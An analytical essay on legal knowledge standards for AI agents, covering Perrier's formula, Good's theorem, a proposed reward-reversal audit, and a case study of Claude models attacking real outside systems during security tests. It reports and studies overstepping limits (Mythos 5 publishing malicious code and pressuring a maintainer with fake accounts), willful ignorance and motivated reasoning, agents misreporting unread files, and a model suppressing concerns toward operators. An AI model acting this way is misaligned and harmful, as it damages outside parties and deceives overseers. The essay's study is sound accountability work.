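In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes comparing an algorithm's injury rate with the combined rate for people and algorithms doing the same kind of work. The algorithm would be negligent if its rate were higher. This provides a baseline even when few comparable algorithms exist, and Diamantis expects the standard to become stricter for AI as algorithms improve and spread.

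It could also demand less as AI agents do more of the scans. Suppose technicians send false all-clears after 4% of scans and agents after 10%. If technicians do 8,000 of every 10,000 scans, the combined rate is 5.2%, and an agent with a 7% rate is negligent. If technicians do only 2,000, the combined rate rises to 8.8%, and the same agent passes. A rate also cannot show that an agent should have known about the fault in a particular scan.

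### The same model, shown the evidence afresh

Fresh copies of the model can help to test for suspicion, and they could also set the standard for what the agent should have concluded. If most of them reach a conclusion from the same evidence, the agent should have reached it too. The developer then cannot object that the standard requires abilities the model lacks.

Anthropic made this comparison when it investigated Mythos 5, which had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the original run and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

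By this standard, Mythos 5 should have known that the systems were real. But the comparison expects too much attention from Mythos 5, because the question pointed the copies to the evidence, while Mythos 5 had to notice it unprompted.

The standard can be too lenient about ability. A model that always misreads "see log" would be judged by its own poor reading ability, which the court refused to allow in Vaughan. Giving the copies the full context creates a similar problem. If they leave the log closed in 95 of 100 reruns, the original agent behaved normally for that model, and the standard would excuse a habit that its developer needs to correct.

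*Operational Agency* (2026) treats a model's ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what was foreseeable, and argues that developers should be charged with knowledge of the risks reflected in their training data. That seems fair for a well-documented danger. But a large model's training data covers a huge range of subjects and contains many false claims, such as the one about the seahorse emoji, so a developer could be charged with "knowing" a great deal that nobody could have picked out in advance.

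If a company sells its agent as a replacement for a technician, a careful technician is the best minimum standard, because that is what the company has led clients to expect. Comparable models can raise the standard for tasks that machines do better. Fresh copies of the agent are more useful for showing whether it failed because it lacked the ability than for setting the standard.

### Perrier's formula

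Choosing a comparator does not settle how much effort to expect of it. Perrier proposed in 2025 to measure how quickly and reliably a company could have established a fact. He wrote the proposal for companies, so applying it to an individual agent is an extension. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Speed.** Take the expected cost of a check, usually in time, and compare it with a reference time chosen for the context. The speed factor is (1 + cost/reference time)⁻¹. It is close to 1 for a very fast check and exactly 0.5 for one that takes the reference time.
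2. **Error.** Estimate how often the check retrieves the wrong material, how often an AI-generated summary misrepresents it, and how often the final verification goes wrong. If these errors are independent, total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error)(1 − generation error)(1 − verification error).
3. **Score.** Multiply the speed factor by (1 − total error).
4. **Best check.** The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available check.
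5. **Threshold.** If that score reaches a chosen threshold, treat the company as knowing the fact.

Suppose the reference time is 60 seconds and the threshold is 0.9. Opening the log takes 2 seconds. The agent retrieves the wrong log 3% of the time and misreads the right one 2% of the time. It reads the log directly, so there is no generation error. The score is

(1 + 2/60)⁻¹ × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92,

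which is enough to impute knowledge of the fault.

Now suppose the scanner kept no log, and the only way to find the fault was to repeat the scan, which takes 10 minutes. With the same error rates, the score is

(1 + 600/60)⁻¹ × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.09,

which is far too low. If both checks are available, only the better score counts, so the company cannot excuse itself by pointing to the slow one.

Perrier uses these scores to restate the main legal standards. The examples in the right-hand column apply those standards to the company that sells the scanning service.

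| Standard | Perrier's version | In the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a check that meets a high threshold, even on cautious estimates of its errors | Its agent opened the log and read about the fault |
| Constructive knowledge | A check that meets a threshold of reasonableness was available, but the company did not run it | Nobody opened the log, although it would have taken 2 seconds |
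| Willful blindness | The company was aware of a high probability and deliberately avoided a check with a score close to 1 | A manager who expected faults told the agents to leave the logs closed |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a check despite clear evidence that it was unreliable, or used a high-stakes system without validating it | The company relied on summaries that its own tests had shown often hide faults |

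The score for willful blindness measures only how easy the check would have been, so the assessor still needs evidence that someone chose to avoid it. In one of Perrier's examples, a senior manager at a financial firm tells staff not to run any new searches for sanctions evasion until the next scheduled audit.

The formula's main advantage is that the two sides in a dispute can test parts of it. They can measure how long the log takes to open and how often the agent misreads it, instead of arguing about whether the fault was "easy" to find.

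Applying the formula to an agent changes which checks count as available. If the company forbids its agents to open logs, the agent's best score may fall to 0.09 while the company's stays at 0.92, because an employee could still open the log. Perrier also counts some checks that a company could have built but did not. For example, if a bank kept an outdated system for detecting money laundering after its competitors had adopted better ones, he would let a regulator argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of a scheme it missed. That may be reasonable for a bank, but an agent in the middle of a task cannot buy better software. The example also depends on a comparison with competitors, so anyone using the formula still has to choose a comparator.

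### Choosing the reference time and threshold

The reference time largely determines the result. The table keeps the errors at 3% and 2% and changes only the reference time.

| Reference time | Score for the 2-second check | Score for the 10-minute check | Knowledge imputed at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.79 | 0.02 | From neither check |
| 60 seconds | 0.92 | 0.09 | From the 2-second check |
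| 1 hour | 0.95 | 0.81 | From the 2-second check |
| 1 day | 0.95 | 0.94 | From both checks |

For fixed error rates, the formula is just a time limit. With a reference time of 60 seconds and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is about 3.4 seconds, so the company would not "know" about a fault in a log that took 4 seconds to open. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises the limit to about 21 seconds. Perrier lets the threshold reflect the stakes, but high stakes could justify either raising or lowering it. A higher threshold protects a company from a serious accusation on weak grounds, but it also excuses more failures to check when clients are in the most danger.

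Perrier's examples need very different reference times. He simulated two invented companies, using a threshold of 0.7. In one test, the company with the older system found everything it needed without error in 5.9 seconds but scored only 0.63, which implies a reference time of about 10 seconds. Elsewhere, he describes an energy company that runs a daily check for signs of price-fixing. The check takes 10 minutes and is 99% accurate, and he says running it gives the company actual knowledge. At a threshold of 0.7, this would require a reference time of at least 24 minutes.

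Different contexts may justify different reference times, but the formula gives no way to choose them. Perrier suggests that regulatory guidance could implicitly set thresholds. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports that every regulator it reviewed was still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI.

The time a check takes should not affect whether an agent is judged to have actual knowledge. If an agent spends 10 minutes repeating the scan and finds the fault, it knows about the fault, even though the check scores 0.09. The time matters only when judging whether an agent that did not run the check should have run it.

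Another problem is that Perrier requires cautious estimates for actual knowledge, so a company could make that knowledge harder to prove by testing its systems less. Suppose the company measured its 3% and 2% error rates on only 200 logs each. At 95% confidence, one of his statistical bounds allows each rate to be almost 9 percentage points higher, which reduces the score for opening the log from 0.92 to about 0.76. Perrier would treat some failures to test as reckless, but recklessness is a separate charge from actual knowledge.

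### A low score does not make a claim false

Perrier confuses access with truth in an example about a medical device. The manufacturer monitors whether the device's failure rate is below 0.05%. One day, a reliable check finds a rate of 0.1%. Perrier concludes that the score is low, and that this "means the proposition of safety is false". The result of the check did reveal the problem, but the check was just as fast and accurate as on any other day, so its score should not have changed.

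The same applies to the scan, where opening the log scores 0.92 whether or not the log records a fault. An assessor must therefore establish separately that there was a fault before using the score to decide whether the company should have known about it.

Even a correctly calculated score can be misleading if it uses the overall error rate, as some of Perrier's suggested measures do. Suppose only 1 in 100 logs records a fault, and a 2-second check labels every log clean. The check is wrong only 1% of the time, so it scores about 0.96 and passes the threshold of 0.9. The company would then be treated as knowing about a fault that the check could never have found. The assessor should instead use the share of real faults that the check misses, which here is 100% and gives a score of zero.

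### Too many easy facts

A more basic problem is that a company or an agent could easily check many facts, most of which it has no reason to think about. Suppose an agent's working folder contains 10,000 files, and it can read any one of them in 2 seconds. Each file scores 0.92, so the agent would count as knowing what is in all of them under the formula, even though reading them all would take more than five and a half hours.

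Philosophers have a similar worry about the theories of extended cognition that Perrier builds on. *Digitally extended knowledge* calls it "cognitive bloat". Many people regard knowledge as an achievement, and it is hard to see what an agent has achieved merely by having access to a file.

Perrier limits his formula to legally relevant facts, which helps, but a folder of security logs could contain thousands of them. The formula also needs to require that something gave the agent a reason to look. Courts already require this in cases of constructive notice, where a bank need not inquire just because a problem is possible. The assessor could also consider the value of information, meaning how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned the fact before acting.

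Under that condition, the scan agent should still have known about the fault, because the words "see log" pointed it to a specific record that it could open in 2 seconds. It would not be expected to know about a fault in another file that nothing had pointed it to, even if that file was just as quick to open.

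## Testing whether the system avoided the truth on purpose

Willful blindness requires that an agent avoided the truth deliberately. An agent that could easily have opened a log may have left it closed because it was careless, hurried or forbidden to look. An assessor can test for deliberate avoidance by changing what the agent stands to gain from ignorance and counting how often it opens the log.

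### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected result for an ideal decision-maker acting alone. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the scan agent earns 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one, and has a credence of 0.7 that the log records a fault. If it doesn't open the log, its best choice is to report a fault, which earns 0.7 on average. If it opens the log first, it always reports correctly and earns 1. The value of information is the difference, 0.3.

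Good's general result is

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) a(h),

where h stands for each possible state of the world, p for each thing the agent might find and a for each act open to it. Cr is the agent's credence, and a(h) is what act a earns if h is true. The left side is what the agent expects to earn if it looks before choosing, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses now. The proof is short. Whichever act is best without looking is still available after every finding, so an agent that looks can always fall back on it, and does better whenever a finding favours another act.

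Ahmed and Salow examine the theorem's conditions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must not use up money or time, make the agent miss other opportunities, or affect the facts on which success depends. The agent must have the same acts to choose from afterwards, maximise its expected earnings, and update its credences by the standard rule of probability.

Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can leave someone worse off if the observation is imprecise, even when looking takes no time or effort. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so an even number seems more likely although the true number is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so someone who bets on odd or even after glancing will always bet wrong.

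A plain-text log is not blurred in this way and takes only two seconds to open. An agent trying to report accurately would therefore open it, and if it doesn't, that needs an explanation.

### When looking costs the agent its reward

Now suppose the agent earns 1 for reporting "clean" and 0 for reporting a fault. It must be honest about what it has seen, so it cannot report "clean" after reading about a fault. A fault report must quote the log, so the agent cannot make one without reading it.

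If the agent leaves the log closed, it reports "clean" and earns 1. If it opens the log, it has a 30% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing, which averages 0.3, so the value of information is now −0.7.

This is consistent with Good's result because looking can now take away one of the agent's options. An agent willing to lie would earn 1 whether it looked or not, so it would have no reason to avoid the log. The incentive to avoid the log comes from combining a one-sided reward with a rule against lying about known faults.

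More generally, if the agent's credence in a fault is c, it loses c on average by looking, so it loses most when it is most suspicious. The agent that earns 1 for accuracy gains the smaller of c and 1 − c by looking, so it gains most when its credence is 0.5. An assessor can use this difference, because stronger evidence of a fault should make the first agent less likely to open the log.

### Reading the incentive off a diagram

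In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such incentives without running the agent. They draw a task as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the agent's decision, its reward and other relevant facts. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent knows that fact when it decides.

One of their criteria identifies facts that could be worth knowing. The analyst adds an arrow from the fact to the decision, then checks whether the fact could still carry information about the reward once the decision and the agent's other observations are fixed. For the choice of report, the two versions of the scan look like this:

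- **Reward for accuracy:** log → reward ← report
- **Reward for "clean":** report → reward

In the first version, the reward depends on both the log and the report, so the agent can benefit from reading the log. In the second, the reward depends only on the report, and knowing what the log records cannot help the agent get more reward.

Another criterion identifies facts that the agent might want to control. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and a task allows one only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the fact, to the reward. Their method covers a single decision, so for the choice of whether to open the log, the analyst has to fix the reporting rule in advance. The chain is then

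open the log? → what the agent has seen → report → reward.

The agent could therefore affect its reward by controlling what it sees. It could also do this when rewarded for accuracy, but then it benefits from seeing more. An assessor needs both criteria to recognise the harmful case, in which the log is not worth knowing about but having seen it affects the reward.

The diagram also suggests repairs. If both reports earned the same amount, the arrow from the report to the reward would disappear, and the system would have no reason to avoid the log. Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks, since it might manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. Their version rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model of the users' original preferences predicts.

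The method cannot measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It also describes what an ideal agent would do in the task. A trained model may not have learned to exploit the incentive, and finding out whether it has requires an experiment.

### How people avoid information

Economists have run such experiments on people since 2007, when Dana, Weber and Kuang published the original design. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) describes that design and reports a replication. One participant chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. In one version, a second participant gets $1 under A and $5 under B, so their interests conflict. In the other version, the second participant gets $5 under A and $1 under B.

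When the choosers knew they were in the conflicting version, 74% picked the fair option, B. A second group of choosers did not know which version a coin flip had selected, but could find out by clicking a button. About half didn't click. Of the choosers in this second group who were in the conflicting version, only 37% picked B.

Some people may have skipped the click because it takes a little effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra replaced the button with two folders that took the same effort to open, only one of which revealed the second participant's payments. Even so, 53% of choosers stayed ignorant, and the share who picked B in the conflicting version fell from 78% to 22%. These rates are imprecise because the experiment had only 54 participants, half of them choosers.

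*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of people avoided information they could easily have obtained. The share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Linh Vu writes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the share fell from 55% to 39%.

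Distraction could explain some of this avoidance, but Vu also reports that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to act altruistically than people who simply received the information. If only distraction kept people ignorant, the two groups should have behaved alike. The British Psychological Society notes that in some of the studies, 20% to 40% of participants said they would pay to stay ignorant. This is stronger evidence, because laziness cannot explain paying for ignorance.

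It is harder to say how much of the avoidance is strategic. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the common theory that people avoid information so that they can be selfish without seeming selfish, even to themselves. They added a control condition that kept the options, the hidden information and the button the same but gave the chooser's payment to a third person. Choosers could no longer benefit themselves, so they had no selfishness to hide.

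Many people still didn't look. Across studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler attributed at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original design to image concerns. The rest may have come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a wish to avoid choosing between other people's interests. An observer who called everyone who didn't click willfully blind would have been wrong about most of them.

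### The reward-reversal audit

An assessor can adapt this method to an AI agent by changing the reward and keeping everything else the same.

1. **Fix the evidence and the cost.** Give the agent the same summary, the same log and the same two-second command in every run.
2. **Reverse the reward.** In half the runs, the agent earns a point for reporting "clean". In the other half, it earns a point for reporting a fault. In both, it must be honest about what it has seen and must quote the log in any fault report.
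3. **Count how often it looks.** Start every run with a fresh context, and decide the number of runs in advance.
4. **Hand over the fact.** In a separate set of runs that reward "clean", put the contents of the log directly into the agent's context and see what it reports.

An agent that earns a point for reporting a fault must quote the log, so it gets nothing if it doesn't read the log and 0.7 points on average if it does. If it didn't have to quote the log, it could report a fault without looking and earn a full point, so it would have a reason to avoid the log under both rewards.

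Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agent opens the log in 90 of 100 runs when a fault report earns the point, and in 40 of 100 when "clean" does. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100),

or about 39 to 61 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large.

The gap may still overstate avoidance, because a reward for finding faults could make the agent search harder than usual. The assessor should add a neutral version in which both reports earn the same reward. If the agent opens the log in 80 of 100 neutral runs, the reward for "clean" accounts for 40 points of the gap, and the reward for finding faults accounts for the other 10.

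These figures also help estimate whether the reward explains the agent's choice in a single run. The agent left 60 logs closed when "clean" earned the point, and would have left about 20 closed under a neutral reward. The reward therefore explains about 40 of the 60, so the chance that it explains any one of them is roughly two in three. This assumes that rewarding "clean" never leads the agent to open a log it would otherwise have left closed.

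The runs in which the agent receives the log show what it reports when it has the information. If it reports the fault in 95 of 100 such runs, it can read the log and is willing to report what it finds, so it earned its reward for reporting "clean" by staying ignorant. If it reports "clean" in 70 of 100, it either misreads the log or lies about it. Asking it to summarise the log when nothing depends on the answer would help distinguish these two explanations.

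The assessor can also vary the evidence to test whether suspicion causes the avoidance. The next set of invented results adds runs in which the summary reads "scan complete".

| Reward | Opens the log after "scan complete" | Opens the log after "see log" |
|---|---|---|
| Same for either report | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Only for "clean" | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The more suspicious summary makes the agent slightly more likely to open the log under neutral rewards, but much less likely to open it when only "clean" earns a point. Ordinary laziness would not produce that pattern, because opening the log takes the same effort in all four conditions.

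*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used a similar design to study concealment by a model that had traded shares on a secret tip. The researchers changed only whether the manager reading its report already knew about the tip. When she did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher in a Gemma model and 13 points higher in a Qwen model. The size of the effect depended on how they framed the question, so an audit should use several wordings in case small differences distort the results.

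A more serious limitation is that the audit describes a reward in the agent's instructions, whereas the original agent may have learned to avoid logs because training rewarded it for doing so. That habit might persist whatever reward the instructions describe, and the audit would then show no gap. To rule this out, a developer would have to train two copies of the agent with opposite rewards, which is expensive for a large model.

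A large gap also doesn't establish that the agent decided to stay ignorant, because training could have produced a reflex that responds to rewards. A trace that reads "if I open this, I will have to report it" is better evidence of a decision. A court that requires a deliberate act might want evidence such as a filter on the log.

### Innocent explanations

Before treating a closed log as avoidance, an assessor should consider other explanations for it.

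| Explanation | In the scan | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent lacks permission, or the log is too long for its context | Run the command from the agent's account |
| Scope limits | The client told it to use only the summary | Repeat the runs with explicit permission to open the log |
| Privacy | The log contains customers' names | Repeat the runs with the names removed |
| Blinding | The agent is giving a second opinion and must not see the first | Check that someone set the rule before the scan and applies it whatever the result |
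| Inattention | The agent never registered the words "see log" | Add a reminder, or allow more reasoning |

Kirfel and colleagues suggest that people may even approve of someone who stays ignorant to remain impartial, such as an examiner who marks papers without seeing the names.

Most of these explanations apply equally under every reward, so they reduce the number of logs the agent opens without creating a gap between the reward conditions. The audit can also show that a stated reason is an excuse. If an agent cites customers' privacy in 45 of 100 runs when reporting "clean" earns the point, but in only 3 of 100 when reporting a fault does, privacy is probably not its reason for leaving logs unopened.

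Inattention is common. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions in agents' working environments and found that agents often came across the solutions but did not use them. The agents did not seem to suspect a trap. They used the solutions more often with a larger reasoning budget, the opposite of what the researchers would expect from deliberate avoidance.

### Experiments on language models

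AI agents often skip material they are required to read, even when nobody has given them an obvious reason to avoid the truth. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. These reports could deceive a client, but the rates alone do not show willful blindness.

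*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the fact that made a task harmful was in an extra email outside the normal steps of the task, agents opened that email in 0% of runs in one setting and 6% in another. Eight of the nine runs that opened it stopped before doing harm. But when the fact was on a page that the task required, a DeepSeek agent received that page in every run and still took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents that never opened the extra email might therefore have gone ahead even if they had read it.

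*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is the most direct study of whether models choose to look at safety evidence. Four models had to decide whether to launch products such as medical or fraud-detection systems, and could inspect safety evidence first or skip it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one earned nothing. Tafveez varied the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspection, and how the prompt presented the evidence across 900 scenarios.

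When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. Models were much more likely to inspect when the problem was severe or when inspecting deducted few points. The probability of a problem had surprisingly little effect. If a problem always makes an uninspected launch fail, inspection is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, minus the points deducted for inspecting. With a 60-point deduction, a model should skip inspection when the probability is 10% and inspect when it is 70%. Yet across all the deductions, that increase in probability raised the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

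Tafveez then separated the cost of looking from the consequences of knowing, using 50 of the scenarios.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty to fix problems | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Free, with that duty and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

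Tafveez concludes that models mostly skip evidence because of its cost or because it threatens their payoff, not because they prefer ignorance. That is a fair reading of three of the models, but the result for o3 is closer to willful blindness than the conclusion suggests. When looking could endanger the launch, o3 left free evidence unread in 60% of runs, and the scan agent avoids the log for much the same reason. The comparison holds only if o3 was avoiding what the evidence might reveal, rather than a delay it expected the request itself to cause.

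None of the models' explanations for skipping counted as strategic ignorance under Tafveez's classification. As Tafveez acknowledges, this is weak evidence that strategic ignorance didn't occur, because any explanation that compared payoffs was put in the expected-value category first. That would have included a scan agent's explanation that "looking earns 0.3 and not looking earns 1".

Models can also be poor at anticipating how knowing something will hurt them. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests models in 60 fictional worlds where an agent can read records and then travel back in time once. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change. Four of the five models read the harmful record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules removed a third to a half of these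 mistakes for three of them. A model that overlooks such a consequence may also overlook the advantage of leaving a log closed, unless training has rewarded it for leaving logs closed.

No published experiment appears to have run the full reward-reversal audit on a language model. Tafveez came closest, but always rewarded a successful launch, without reversing which answer earned the points.

### Motivated reasoning

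An agent can also avoid the truth after opening the log, by interpreting it to support the report it prefers. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of motivated reasoning. Anthropic also reported it in security incidents in 2026.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on each of five tasks. One copy earned rewards for complying with harmful requests. The other four earned rewards for recommending, respectively, a risky option, a safe option, an immediate payment, and a larger, later payment. The researchers then gave each copy a "constitution", a set of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned.

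Over ten rounds of training, the copies increasingly ignored the constitution and wrote more strained arguments for doing so. One argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and raise awareness of racism. Copies that had learned to prefer risk and copies that had learned to prefer safety both did this, so a general preference for caution cannot explain the arguments. The experiment reversed the reward during training, but it tested how the models interpreted principles, not whether they looked for facts.

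Howe and Carroll measured the trend with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored each reasoning trace from 1 for genuine to 5 for fully motivated. One of the researchers also rated 50 traces from one task. The two scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. The researchers then grouped the scores into low and high and measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, which was 0.80 (1 is perfect).

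The main test may exaggerate the effect because its instructions asked the model for the correct answer before it worked through the constitution. That order encourages a model to justify an answer it has already given. With simpler instructions, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

In *Catching rationalization in the act* (March 2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin detected motivated reasoning from the activations of three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. They labelled the model's reasoning motivated if the hint made it switch to the suggested answer, and aligned if it chose that answer either way. They excluded reasoning traces that mentioned the hint.

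Probes trained on these labels could predict motivated reasoning before the model began its trace, and could detect it afterwards. Both studies found that monitors reading a model's reasoning can miss motivated reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's label covers more than the term usually means. Their probes detect that a hint changed the model's answer, which does not always mean the model distorted the evidence to reach a favoured conclusion. For example, following an expert's advice can be sensible, even if the model should admit to doing it.

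The reward-reversal audit could supply better labels for the scan. An assessor would show the agent the same ambiguous log under opposite rewards and ask what it means. If the agent calls an entry routine when rewarded for answering "clean" and calls the same entry a fault when rewarded for reporting a fault, its interpretation depends on the reward. A probe trained on such pairs might identify an agent that had reasoned its way to a credence of 0.95 that the scan was clean, whereas a probe for belief alone would show only that the agent was sincere.

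## A worked case: models that attacked real systems they called simulated

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Most wrote in their reasoning traces that the systems were simulated or part of the test. Anthropic then re-ran the models many times to find out what they had known, so we can now apply the standards to real evidence instead of an invented credence.

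Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant must break into a target computer and find hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. This was false, because a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

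| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its assigned target and broke into a neighbouring system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Real, but part of the exercise |
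| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Could not reach its target or end the task, and broke into another organisation's machine | Part of the exercise |

### How Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the models acted under a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is roughly a model's failure to do what its developers intend.

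The same report contained evidence against this account. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 on August 4. Its researchers were more cautious than Anthropic had been. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they were not yet sure to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional test. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited motivated reasoning and recklessness as causes, along with the faulty set-up, and treated what the models had known as an open question.

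On September 9 Anthropic withdrew its original claim. It said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly and should not have asserted so strongly what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now concludes that Mythos 5's reading of the evidence was poorly justified and perhaps not entirely genuine, but it does not claim that the model knew the truth.

### What Mythos 5 treated as likely

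The earlier comparison showed that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, because fresh copies read 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original trace, the model read about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

The trace shows direct signs of suspicion, not just an ability to recognise evidence. Mythos 5 noted that a website's use of bot defences "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it asked whether the internet was real, acknowledged that a real upload would be an attack, and concluded that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. It did nothing to check that conclusion.

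Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, around action 70, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Signs of a real internet had accumulated throughout, so a model weighing them properly should have become more likely to acknowledge the risk.

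These percentages are shares of answers, not probabilities the model assigned, since a model could mention a 5% risk in every answer. When a questioner asked Mythos 5 for a number, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it said the figure had been a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it retreated to certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

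Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic says this effect is not large, but thinks it suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people.

### Evidence that changed its words but not its actions

Anthropic added signs that the internet was real and re-ran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan. The share of traces in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the new evidence. In one trace, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

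Only an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from following its original plan. When Anthropic added a line saying the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic calls this negligent, because many of the steps in the model's plan, such as searching for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to belong in an exercise. In five places in the trace, the model responded to signs of a real internet by observing that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so these remarks are weak evidence that the model did not care whether it harmed anyone.

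A second case involving Mythos 5 comes from UK AISI, which ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code.

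Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran that attack without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope when asked about it. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in all but three of the 25 runs.

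These results are the best evidence that Mythos 5 can attack people it knows to be real. But the answers came from separate runs, and a question can make a model consider a danger it would otherwise have overlooked. In the runs where models attacked, the possibility of real harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of their traces, depending on the model. The edited summaries also contained much clearer information than Mythos 5 had during the incident.

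Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Human programmers commonly use such assistants, so the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, and it should barely change one's credence. Mythos 5 occasionally argued that when several independent sources agreed on the date, this was a sign of a very good simulation. It gave more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

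### Readings of the model's internal state

Anthropic looked for unspoken doubts with two tools. One describes a model's activations in writing, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

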